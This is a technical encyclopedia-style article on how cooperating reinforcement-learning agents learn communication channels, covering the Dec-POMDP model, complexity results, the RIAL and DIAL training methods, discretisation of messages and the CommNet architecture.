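# Learned communication channels among cooperating reinforcement-learning agents

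## Cooperating agents, partial observation and the need for a channel

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. At each time step, each agent receives its own observation and takes its own action. For example, a separate agent might drive each car at a road junction with blind corners. Each agent observes only its own position and route, and at each step it either moves its car forward or brakes. Two cars collide if they occupy the same square. Always braking holds up traffic, but an agent that never brakes will eventually collide with another car. To choose well, an agent needs to know whether another car is about to enter the junction. Its observation does not include this information, and more training will not add it, but a message from the other car could provide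 it.

Engineers used to write the rules for such messages by hand. Since 2016, researchers have increasingly let the agents' neural networks learn them instead. A message is usually a short list of numbers that one agent's network produces and another's takes as input. The numbers get their meaning during training, which favors messages that raise the team's score. The channel is the whole path from the sender's message to the receiver's input, including how several messages are combined.

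### The formal problem

The usual model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- $N$ agents;
- a set of states $s$, each a complete description of the environment (where every car is and where it is going), with a probability for each starting state;
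- a set of actions for each agent, so that one choice per agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$;
- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which gives a single number to the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function giving the probability of each combination of observations;
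- a horizon $H$ (the number of steps), or a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Since an agent never observes the state directly, remembering past observations and actions usually helps. Its local history $h_i$ is the sequence of its own observations and actions so far, and its policy $\pi_i$ maps that history to an action or to probabilities over actions. A joint policy is one policy per agent, and solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest expected return. This is difficult because the reward depends on every agent's actions, while each policy takes only one agent's history as input.

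*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) adds messages by splitting each time step into two stages. Agents first observe and send messages, then read the messages they have received and act. Each agent therefore needs one rule for choosing messages and another for choosing actions, and the reward can include a penalty for sending.

### What a channel is worth in theory

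Planning for cooperating agents is extremely hard when they cannot exchange messages. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) asked how much computation it takes to decide whether some joint policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps, when the planner has a full description of the environment. For two or more agents the problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time method can solve it, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. For a single agent, the problem is P-complete (solvable in polynomial time) if the agent observes the full state, and PSPACE-complete (solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though known methods take exponential time) if it does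 not. The result dates from 2000, but this section cites this paper and the two others on complexity by the years they were reposted online.

The proof uses a tiling problem to show where the hardness comes from. The environment picks two squares of a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break the rules: the same square must get the same tile, and neighbouring squares must get tiles that fit together. Because neither agent knows the other's square, they can be safe in every case only if both follow the same plan for tiling the entire grid, and finding such a plan is NEXP-complete. If the agents could tell each other their squares before answering, they would need only two tiles that suit that pair.

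Amato gives a simpler intuition by counting policies. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, an agent can face $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ different histories, so it has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, and a pair of agents has $128^2 = 16{,}384$. These numbers grow rapidly with the horizon. But counting does not explain why the problem is harder for two decision-makers than for one, because a central controller receiving both observation streams would have even more policies to choose from, $4^{21}$ or about 4.4 trillion. The controller can work backwards, choosing the best joint action for one history at a time. Two separated agents cannot do this, because the right action for one depends on what the other would do under every history it might have had.

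Pynadath and Tambe showed that free communication removes this obstacle. They assumed that messages don't reduce the team's reward, arrive at once and without error, and can carry an agent's whole observation. Under those conditions, no message policy does better than sending every observation to everyone. A team that shares everything can work out what agents who withheld information or lied would have sent and done, and copy their actions. Once every agent has the same full record, the team can plan as a single decision-maker controlling all the agents. The table gives their results.

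| | Each agent observes the full state | Only the combined observations reveal the state | Even the combined observations leave doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Messages at any cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free messages | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The middle row shows that when sending messages carries a penalty, the worst case is as hard as having no channel. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) reach the same conclusion in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, because the penalty may be so high that the best policy is never to send a message, which leaves the planner with the original problem. They also find that if the combined observations reveal the state and every message carries the same penalty, sending raw observations works as well as any other language. This no longer holds when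 the penalties differ. For example, two robots trying to meet on a grid might do better to send one coordinate instead of two, or just the distance to a landmark.

These theorems concern the effort of finding the best plan, not how much reward a team gains from messages on a particular task. The single decision-maker they treat as the ideal also requires a lot of computation. With twenty cars and two actions each, it must choose among $2^{20}$ joint actions, more than a million, at every step. Learned channels also fall short of the ideal conditions. In *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019), for instance, a message is a short vector that arrives one time step after the agent sends it. The theory therefore gives a good reason to want a channel but little help in designing one with limited capacity.

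### How the agents learn

The agents in this literature learn from repeated attempts, called episodes, without the known model of the environment that a planner starts from. Their policies are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a simple non-linear function. Training a network requires a measure of error and a way to work out how each weight affects it. Backpropagation works this out by starting at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer. The result is the gradient, which gives how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

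The activations inside the network form its hidden state, a vector that summarises what the agent has seen and received. In a recurrent network, the hidden state carries over from one time step to the next and serves as the agent's memory. The LSTM and the GRU are two recurrent designs common in this field. Das and colleagues use a GRU with a hidden state of 128 numbers.

A last layer turns the hidden state into one score per action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

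$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax function turns scores of 2 for "brake" and 0 for "gas" into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The agent samples its action from these probabilities. Several architectures also use softmax to weight each incoming message.

No teacher tells the agents which action was right; they get only the reward. The policy gradient method gets round this by making actions that preceded a good outcome more probable. In its basic form, REINFORCE, the weights $\theta$ change after each episode in proportion to

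$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\Big(\sum_{k \ge t} r_k - b_t\Big).$$

The first factor is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. The bracket holds the reward collected from that moment on, minus a baseline $b_t$ that predicts this reward. The update makes the action more likely if the reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) introduced CommNet in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* and trained their agents this way on the tasks where reward was the only signal. The method works but is noisy, because the reward that follows an action also depends on luck and on what the other agents did.

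Another approach is to estimate how good actions are. The Q-value $Q(h, a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ at history $h$ and following the policy from then on. Q-learning improves its estimates a step at a time. In the simplest case, with the state $s$ visible, it applies

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and the square bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas. The actor is the policy network. The critic is a second network that estimates future reward, and its estimate takes the place of the noisy sum of rewards in the policy gradient.

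Most systems in this field also use parameter sharing, in which all agents use a single set of weights. The agents still behave differently because each feeds its own observation and history into the common network. Das and colleagues report that sharing the weights speeds up learning considerably.

### Why other learners make the ground move

The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent learn alone and treat the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is sound as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, because the learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. This no longer holds once the other agents learn too.

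Suppose one agent at the junction has learned to brake because the cars from its left never stop. The agents on the left are punished for the same collisions, so they start to brake too. Now both sides wait, and the first agent's estimate of the value of braking is out of date, although the road hasn't changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It also undermines experience replay, a standard technique in which a learner stores past episodes and trains on them again, because the stored episodes show partners that no longer behave that way. *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) gives both problems as reasons why independent learners do poorly.

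*A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) lists messages among the ways to reduce guesswork, since they can give an agent its partners' observations or intentions. This seems right, but a learned channel adds its own instability, because the meaning of a message drifts while the sender's network is still changing.

A more common remedy is to relax the separation during training only. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines centralised training with decentralised execution as a scheme in which the training program may use the global state, all agents' actions or their hidden states, while each deployed agent acts on its own observation and whatever communication the setting allows. A joint critic fits this scheme well because it uses all agents' information to guide their learning and is not needed afterwards. Amato places the scheme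 between full central control throughout and fully separate learning throughout, and calls it the most common of the three. Communicating systems vary in how much of their training is centralised.

### Two test tasks

Two small simulated worlds recur in the experiments. The first is the traffic junction of Sukhbaatar and colleagues. Cars enter a grid at random from the edges, each with a randomly assigned route, and leave at the end of it. The only actions are gas, which moves the car one square along its route, and brake. Two cars on the same square collide, which incurs a 10-point penalty but has no other effect, so both drive on. Every car also incurs a penalty of $0.01\tau$ points per step, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since it arrived. A car that stays for 40 steps therefore adds about 8 points in penalties, nearly as much as a collision. An episode counts as a success if it contains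 no collisions, however slow the traffic.

| Level | Grid | Roads | Most cars at once | Entry points | Chance of a new car per step and entry (start to end of training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7×7 | one junction, one-way | 5 | 2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Medium | 14×14 | one junction, two-way | 10 | 4 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Hard | 18×18 | four junctions, two-way | 20 | 8 | 0.02 to 0.05 |

The arrival rate rises during training so that the agents face light traffic first. Singh and colleagues say in the text of their appendix that the medium level has two junctions and 20 cars, but their own table and the original paper both list one junction and 10 cars. The level names are a little misleading because new cars are much rarer on the hard grid, and agents without a channel can fail more often on medium than on hard.

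A car's field of view matters at least as much as the level. In the original version and in Das and colleagues' version, each agent observes the 3×3 block of squares around its car. Singh and colleagues remove this vision, leaving each agent only its own location, route and previous action, so the agents cannot solve the task without messages. A success rate from one version is therefore of little use for judging a method tested on the other.

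In the second task, predator-prey, several predators search a grid for a prey that does not move. Singh and colleagues use 3 predators on a 5×5 grid, 5 on 10×10 and 10 on 20×20, with at most 20, 40 and 80 steps. (Their appendix lists 5, 10 and 20 predators, which does not match their results.) A predator moves one square in any of four directions or stays put, and it sees either only its own square or the squares next to it as well. It loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the prey, and then remains there and collects a reward at every step. With $n$ predators on the prey, that reward depends on the variant:

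- cooperative: $0.05 \times n$ for each of them, so every new arrival benefits those already there;
- mixed: $0.05$ each, whatever the others do;
- competitive: $0.05 / n$ each, so that they divide a fixed amount.

With three predators on the prey, each receives 0.15 points per step in the cooperative variant, 0.05 in the mixed variant and about 0.017 in the competitive variant. A predator that has found the prey therefore gains reward by calling the others in the cooperative variant, neither gains nor loses in the mixed one, and loses reward in the competitive one. Predators in the competitive variant still share some interests, since exchanging information early may help them all find the prey sooner. The mixed and competitive variants fall outside the Dec-POMDP, which requires one common reward, but they are useful here for testing whether agents learn to keep quiet. In some experiments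 the prey is also a learning agent that can use the channel. It receives 0.05 points for every step before a predator finds it, which gives it an incentive to stay silent.

### From written protocols to learned ones

For a long time, designers fixed the language in advance and agents only used it. KQML, a standard from the 1990s that Goldman and Zilberstein cite, specified what kinds of messages software agents could exchange. In an example from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, robot soccer players broadcast their position and distance from the ball at every time step.

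Some designers also wrote rules for when agents should send messages. In a system that Jennings described in 1995, an agent announced that the team had reached its goal as soon as it believed this. Tambe's STEAM, from 1997, multiplied the probability that some teammates would miss the news and keep working by the penalty for their doing so, and sent the message only if the product exceeded the penalty for sending it. When Pynadath and Tambe later compared this rule with the best possible decision, they found that it sent too many messages in a wide range of situations. Since the rule was sensible and its author knew the field well, this suggests that such rules are hard to design by hand.

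Researchers had tried to learn the protocol itself before 2016, but on a small scale. Sukhbaatar and colleagues cite Kasai and colleagues and Varshavskaya and colleagues, who used tabular reinforcement learning, which stores a separate value for each situation and so cannot handle many of them. Giles and Jim evolved a protocol by keeping and varying the candidates that scored well. Guestrin and colleagues learned the messages passed between the parts of one large planning problem. In 2016, researchers began using deep networks to produce both actions and messages, and training could adjust the two together.

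Anyone who builds a channel still has to make the choices that the old protocols made explicitly, or arrange for training to make them. Zhu and colleagues sort the field along nine dimensions, and Chen et al., in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, ask who communicates with whom, when, what and why. For the channel itself, four decisions matter most:

- What to say: a raw observation, an intended action, or some or all of the hidden state.
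- When: at every step, or only when a message seems worth sending.
- To whom: everyone, the nearest agents, or those for whom the message is relevant.
- How to combine what arrives: by averaging the messages, weighting them or stringing them together.

With a free and perfect channel, the simple answer to the first three is to send everything to everyone all the time. The fourth remains even then, because a car at the hard junction may receive three messages at one moment and nineteen a little later, and the same network has to use them in both cases.

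## How a message gets a training signal

The sender's network starts with random weights, so its messages carry no usable meaning and the receiver gains nothing by acting on them. Training has to give the messages a meaning and teach the receiver to respond to it, and each depends on the other.

### The bootstrapping problem

Suppose a car at the junction sends a 1 when it is about to enter and a 0 otherwise. This is a good code, but it brings no reward until the other car brakes when it receives a 1. If the other car drives on, the team incurs the collision penalty and the sender becomes less likely to send a 1 next time. The receiver can't learn to brake on a 1 while the 1s arrive at random. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) cites this mutual dependence as the reason agents rarely discover a protocol through random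 exploration.

Agents may fail to start communicating even when their messages happen to be slightly informative. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains that if one action is clearly best without any message, a weak hint does not change which action is best. Suppose braking loses 1 point, a collision loses 10, and another car is coming 5% of the time. Driving on then loses 0.5 points on average, which is better than braking. A message that raises the probability to 8% makes no difference, because braking is better only above 10%. The receiver does best to ignore such messages, so the sender gets no feedback that would improve them.

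Many training methods also reward random behaviour to encourage exploration, which keeps the messages close to random. Eccles and colleagues often saw agents that never used the channel. Agents that started using it went on to find a protocol that was at least locally optimal, so the main difficulty is getting them to start.

### RIAL: a message as an action

Foerster and colleagues proposed two methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is another action. Each agent has a recurrent network with two sets of outputs. $Q_u$ estimates the value of each environment action, and $Q_m$ estimates the value of each message. The agent picks the highest-valued option from each set, except that it chooses at random 5% of the time. Using separate sets keeps the network small because 5 actions and 16 messages need only 21 outputs, instead of 80 with one output per combination.

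Q-learning trains both sets of outputs on the team's reward. Two changes to the standard method proved essential: switching off experience replay because of non-stationarity, and giving each agent its own previous action and message as inputs.

In RIAL, the sender learns how good a message was only from the reward that follows. If the receiver misreads a helpful message, the message's estimated value still falls.

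### DIAL: passing the receiver's error back

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the agents' networks during training. The sender's message is a vector of real numbers that feeds directly into the receiver's network, as if the two networks were successive parts of a larger one. Backpropagation can then continue from the receiver into the sender. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{receiver}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{sender}}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{receiver}}}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_{\text{sender}}},$$

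where $L_{\text{receiver}}$ is the squared error of the receiver's Q-value. The first factor gives how a small change in the message would change that error, and the second gives how the sender's weights affect the message.

DIAL gives the sender a direction of improvement for every component of its message, whereas RIAL gives it only one number for the message it chose. DIAL's gradient also runs back through later messages, so a message can get credit for a reward many steps afterwards.

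The tasks in the paper allow only discrete messages at run time, so DIAL has to convert its real numbers into bits. The discretise/regularise unit (DRU) does this:

$$\text{DRU}(m) = \begin{cases} \text{Logistic}\big(\mathcal{N}(m,\sigma)\big) & \text{in training,} \\ 1 \text{ if } m > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{at run time.} \end{cases}$$

In training, the unit draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At run time it keeps only the sign of $m$. A message with four components can therefore take $2^4 = 16$ values, for which RIAL would need 16 outputs.

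### Why RIAL's signal cancels

An appendix to the paper analyses a game small enough to work through by hand. Agent 1 observes a random bit $s^1$ and sends a one-bit message $m^1$. Agent 2 observes another random bit $s^2$, receives the message and chooses a binary action $a^2$. The reward is

$$r = (-1)^{s^1+s^2+a^2},$$

which is $+1$ if the three numbers add up to an even number and $-1$ if they don't. The agents can win every time if agent 1's message reveals $s^1$ and agent 2 picks the action that makes the sum even.

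Before they have a protocol, agent 2's action has nothing to do with $s^1$, so its average reward is 0 whatever it does. Agent 1 knows $s^1$ but not what agent 2 will observe or do, and averaged over those the reward for either message is also 0. The expected error that drives RIAL's learning is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta Q(s^1,m^1)\big] = Q(s^1,m^1) - \mathbb{E}_{s^2,a^2}[r] = 0 - 0 = 0$$

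for every message. Single games still produce errors of $+1$ and $-1$, but on average they favour neither message.

DIAL's sender instead receives the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{s^2,a^2}\left[\big(Q(s^2,m^1,a^2) - r\big)\,\frac{\partial Q(s^2,m^1,a^2)}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m^1(s^1)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

The first factor averages to zero, as in RIAL. But the second factor depends on what the receiver observed and did, so it weights the positive and negative errors differently. For example, suppose the receiver's random starting weights give $Q = c\,(-1)^{s^2+a^2}\,m$, where $c$ is a small positive number. The table shows the four possible cases when $s^1 = 0$.

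| $s^2$ | $a^2$ | Reward $r$ | Error $Q - r$ (approx.) | $\partial Q/\partial m$ | Error × $\partial Q/\partial m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | $+c$ | $-c$ |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | $-c$ | $-c$ |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | $-c$ | $-c$ |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | $+c$ | $-c$ |

The errors add up to zero, but the products all have the same sign. Training moves against the gradient, so $m$ rises when $s^1 = 0$. When $s^1 = 1$, every product is $+c$ and $m$ falls. The two messages move apart and become more useful to the receiver, whose training then increases $c$.

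The argument applies to the start of training. If a RIAL receiver already happened to respond helpfully to messages, its sender would get a signal too. DIAL has a similar requirement, since its gradient is zero if the receiver's output doesn't depend on the message, but random starting weights nearly always provide some dependence.

### The switch riddle and the digit games

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods, with and without parameter sharing, against agents that shared parameters but had no channel. Their first task comes from a riddle about prisoners in isolated cells. Each day the warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The switch is a one-bit channel that only the prisoner in the room can read. That prisoner can set it and can also announce that everyone has now visited the room. A correct announcement earns the team 1 point and a false one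 loses 1 point. The game ends without reward if nobody makes an announcement within the time limit, which was 6 days for three prisoners and 10 for four.

Even this small game has a vast number of possible policies. On any day a prisoner is outside the room, inside with the switch on, or inside with it off, so there are $3^t$ possible histories by day $t$. Two actions and two messages give four choices for each history. Over 10 days, one prisoner has $3 + 9 + \dots + 3^{10} = 88{,}572$ histories and $4^{88572}$ policies. The whole team of four has $4^{354288}$, the figure Foerster and colleagues give in the proceedings version of the paper, correcting an early version that gave $4^{88572}$ for the team.

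With three prisoners, all four methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with parameter sharing was by far the fastest. The protocol it learned uses the switch to record whether one or two prisoners have visited. From the third day on, a prisoner visiting for the first time makes the announcement if the switch is set to "two" and changes it to "two" if it is set to "one". With four prisoners, DIAL with sharing again did best. DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL with sharing, and RIAL without sharing did no better than agents with no channel.

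The other two tasks use MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In the colour-digit game, each of two agents sees a red or green digit, sends one bit and then picks a binary action. The reward for agent $a$, whose partner is $a'$, is

$$2(-1)^{u^a + c^a + d^{a'}} + (-1)^{u^a + d^a + c^{a'}},$$

where $u$ is the action, $c$ the colour and $d$ the digit. A bit that reveals whether the digit is odd or even lets the partner secure the first term, worth 2 points. A bit that reveals the colour secures only the second, worth 1. The reward has the same cancelling structure as the game in the appendix. In the multi-step game, the agents exchange one bit per step and must guess each other's digit at the fifth step. Only four of the bits arrive in time, which is just enough to tell ten digits apart.

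DIAL clearly beat RIAL on both games, though it needed parameter sharing to reach the best protocol. In the colour-digit game, RIAL fluctuated between poor protocols. In the multi-step game, RIAL learned nothing, while DIAL's agents developed a four-bit binary code for the digits.

These results are good evidence that the receiver's gradient helps, although the teams had at most four agents and needed to exchange only a few bits. Parameter sharing does not seem necessary in every task. In *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language* (2016), Jorge, Kågebäck and colleagues trained two agents with separate weights using a variant of DIAL, and report that the agents learned a nearly optimal strategy. One agent saw two or four faces and asked questions using a small invented vocabulary. The other saw only the correct face and answered yes or no.

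### Why noise makes messages discrete

A real number can carry far more than one bit. During training, a sender could learn to use 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to mean three different things, but all three would become a 1 at run time. Foerster and colleagues call this over-encoding, and the DRU adds noise to prevent it.

The logistic function is steep around 0 and almost flat far from it. At $\sigma = 2$, a message of $m = 1$ typically becomes a random number between $-1$ and 3, which the function maps to anything from 0.27 to 0.95, so the receiver can hardly tell it from a message of $-1$. A message of $m = 8$ typically becomes a number between 6 and 10, and the function maps all of these to almost exactly 1. The receiver can reliably distinguish only large positive messages from large negative ones, so training pushes the sender's outputs towards those two extremes. In the switch riddle, the outputs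 formed two separate clusters when the channel was noisy and stayed centred on 0 when it wasn't.

At $\sigma = 2$, about one bit per component survives. The paper's first, rough estimate of two bits is inconsistent with its own assumptions. Two bits require four distinguishable levels, but the estimate assumes a usable input range about 10 units wide and a spacing of six standard deviations, or 12 units, between messages. A more careful calculation in the same appendix, based on how far the received values overlap, gives only two distinguishable levels once $\sigma$ exceeds 2.

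Agents need more noise when they have more to gain from over-encoding. In the multi-step digit game, $\sigma = 0.5$ was enough when the agents could exchange all four bits. When they were limited to one bit, they had a strong incentive to encode more information in it, and at the same noise level their performance fell to about 70% of its training value once the messages became bits. In Jorge and colleagues' work, weak noise allowed over-encoding, but strong noise could stop the agents from learning anything. The researchers therefore raised $\sigma$ steadily from 0.1 to 1 during training, which let the agents establish a protocol before the noise forced it to become discrete.

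Noise can have this effect even when no gradient passes between agents. *Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (2017) describes an earlier experiment in which a sender and a receiver learned separately to use two continuous signals. The signals became almost binary when the channel was noisy and stayed irregular without noise, though the receiver reached its goal in both cases.

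### Other ways to train a discrete channel

Rounding a number to 0 or 1 blocks backpropagation because a small change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. The DRU avoids this by not rounding until run time. Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, compared it with four alternatives:

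- The straight-through estimator (STE) sends rounded bits from the start. For the gradient, it pretends that the rounding did not happen.
- The Gumbel-softmax (GS) treats the sender's output as the probability of a 1 and sends a smooth approximation of a random draw. At run time it makes a real draw, so some randomness remains.
- ST-DRU adds the DRU's noise and then rounds, but uses the DRU's smooth gradient.
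- ST-GS does the same with the Gumbel-softmax.

In the matching task, each agent receives a number, broadcasts one message and then judges whether everyone received the same number. The team scores a point for each correct agent. In the speaker-listener task, one agent knows which of three landmarks is the target and another has to go there. Scores in this second task are negative because they depend on the listener's remaining distance from the target. The table gives average scores over five runs.

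| Task | DRU | STE | GS | ST-DRU | ST-GS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, 5 agents, 256 numbers (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Matching, 10 agents, 2 numbers, bit errors (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker-listener, Q-learning | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
| Speaker-listener, joint critic | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |
| One speaker, several listeners, joint critic | −29.3 | −26.8 | −19.6 | −19.5 | −26.8 |

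On the first task, agents trained with the STE scored close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, while those trained with the other methods only began to improve after 15,000. The other methods all add noise, which obscures the messages until the sender learns to produce large outputs, but also makes the agents try different messages. In the second task, the environment flipped a random bit in half of the messages, so the agents needed a code that still worked when a bit was flipped. With the STE, they never found one and scored about as well as guessing.

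Vanneste and colleagues recommend ST-DRU as the only method that never failed. This seems a little generous, because ST-DRU did almost as badly as the STE on the speaker-listener task with Q-learning. The ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. In *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier version with fewer tasks, Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues considered DRU, ST-DRU and ST-GS about equally good for general use.

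A different method lets agents send truly discrete messages during training and still get an unbiased gradient. Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, found that agents using it learned about as fast and performed about as well as agents sending real-valued messages on two multi-robot tasks. The sender and receiver must generate the same random numbers. To send 0.234 over a channel that divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, the sender adds a shared random number, say 0.03, and gets 0.264. This falls in bin 2, which covers 0.2 to 0.3, so it sends a 2. The receiver takes the middle of that bin, 0.25, and subtracts the same 0.03 to get 0.22. The remaining error is random and does not depend on the original number, so in training the channel acts as added noise, and the receiver's gradient passes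 through it unchanged.

*Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to numbers of any size and tested it in four existing architectures. In a predator-prey task with ten predators, the extended method raised the success rates of two of the architectures by more than 155% and 75% compared with straight-through rounding. Rounding remained competitive in some cases, such as TarMAC on the hard traffic junction task.

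Designers can avoid the problem if the link can carry real numbers. Sukhbaatar and colleagues designed CommNet to send continuous vectors both in training and at run time, and used discrete messages only as a baseline. Discrete messages may still have some advantages. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), four agents exchanged messages about collisions between objects. Discrete and continuous messages gave similar accuracy, but training collapsed in 5 of 20 continuous runs and in none of the 20 discrete ones. Individual parts of the discrete messages also corresponded more closely to individual physical properties.

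### When there is no gradient, or no obvious channel

DIAL needs access to both agents' networks during training, which, as *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) points out, moves training towards centralisation. Eccles and colleagues kept their agents separate, as in RIAL, and added two terms to the training objective. The first encourages the sender to use different messages in different situations. It minimises

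$$-\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\overline{\pi_M}) + \big(\mathcal{H}(m \mid x) - \mathcal{H}_{\text{target}}\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of randomness, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the first part. That part makes the messages varied overall. The second keeps their randomness in any given situation $x$ near a target, typically half the maximum. Removing the randomness entirely would make the messages more informative, but in practice it led to poor solutions.

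The other term encourages the receiver to respond. It compares the receiver's action probabilities with an estimate of what they would be without messages, and rewards the difference. Both terms are meant to get the agents to use the channel, so that the team's reward can shape how they use it. Neither term teaches a useful protocol, since most ways of reacting to a message are harmful. In a treasure-hunting task, agents trained this way learned to communicate more consistently.

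All these methods assume the agents have a working channel from the start. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that must first find one. In its maze, a sender knows which of two exits is correct, and a receiver in another room has to choose. Messages get through only when both agents are in working phone booths. The right exit earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 0.5, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

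Their method first rewards the sender for being where its actions affect what the receiver observes. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(A^1;O^2) = \mathcal{H}(A^1) + \mathcal{H}(O^2) - \mathcal{H}(A^1,O^2),$$

where $A^1$ is the sender's action and $O^2$ the receiver's observation. It is zero wherever the sender's actions make no difference to the receiver. In this first stage the agents learn to reach the booths without giving the messages any meaning. DIAL then trains them to use the channel.

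The combined method scored well above 0.25, while every standard method that Lo and colleagues tried did no better than guessing. Their own method also fell to that level when they removed either the mutual-information terms or DIAL. In a maze with several booths, the sender also learned to prefer a booth that lost no messages to a closer one that lost half. But the method needs a simulator to calculate the mutual information, and the researchers had to choose by trial and error when to switch from the first stage to the second.

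## CommNet: averaging the messages of all other agents

DIAL passes the receiver's error back to the sender, but its tests involved at most four agents. CommNet, the network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, can handle larger teams of changing size because it gives each agent the plain average of the other agents' messages. Each agent sends its hidden state as its message, so it needs no separate message output.

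### One forward pass

With $J$ agents, the computation from observations to actions runs as follows.

1. An encoder $r$ turns agent $j$'s observation $s_j$ into a first hidden state, $h_j^0 = r(s_j)$. The incoming message $c_j^0$ starts at zero.
2. A module $f^i$, itself a small neural network, combines the agent's hidden state with what it has received:
$$h_j^{i+1} = f^i(h_j^i, c_j^i).$$
3. The channel gives each agent the average of the other agents' new hidden states, which is the total minus the agent's own, divided by $J-1$:
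$$c_j^{i+1} = \frac{\big(h_1^{i+1} + \dots + h_J^{i+1}\big) - h_j^{i+1}}{J-1}.$$
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for $K$ communication rounds, all within one time step of the environment.
5. A decoder $q$, a single layer followed by a softmax, turns the last hidden state $h_j^K$ into action probabilities, and the agent samples its action from them.

All agents share the same encoder, modules and decoder. The first module receives no messages because $c_j^0$ is zero. Taken literally, the equations therefore allow only one exchange of messages to affect the action when $K = 2$, the setting used in most of the experiments without memory.

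Every step before action sampling is differentiable, so backpropagation can run from a receiver's action to all the senders. Averaging gives each sender the same share of the receiver's gradient, $1/(J-1)$, whether or not its message was useful.

### Any number of agents, in any order

If a module is a single layer, it computes $h_j^{i+1} = \sigma(H h_j^i + C c_j^i)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, $H$ holds the weights for the agent's own hidden state and $C$ those for the average. For three agents, the whole round is one layer of a larger network:

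$$\begin{pmatrix} h_1^{i+1} \\ h_2^{i+1} \\ h_3^{i+1} \end{pmatrix} = \sigma\left[\begin{pmatrix} H & C/2 & C/2 \\ C/2 & H & C/2 \\ C/2 & C/2 & H \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} h_1^i \\ h_2^i \\ h_3^i \end{pmatrix}\right].$$

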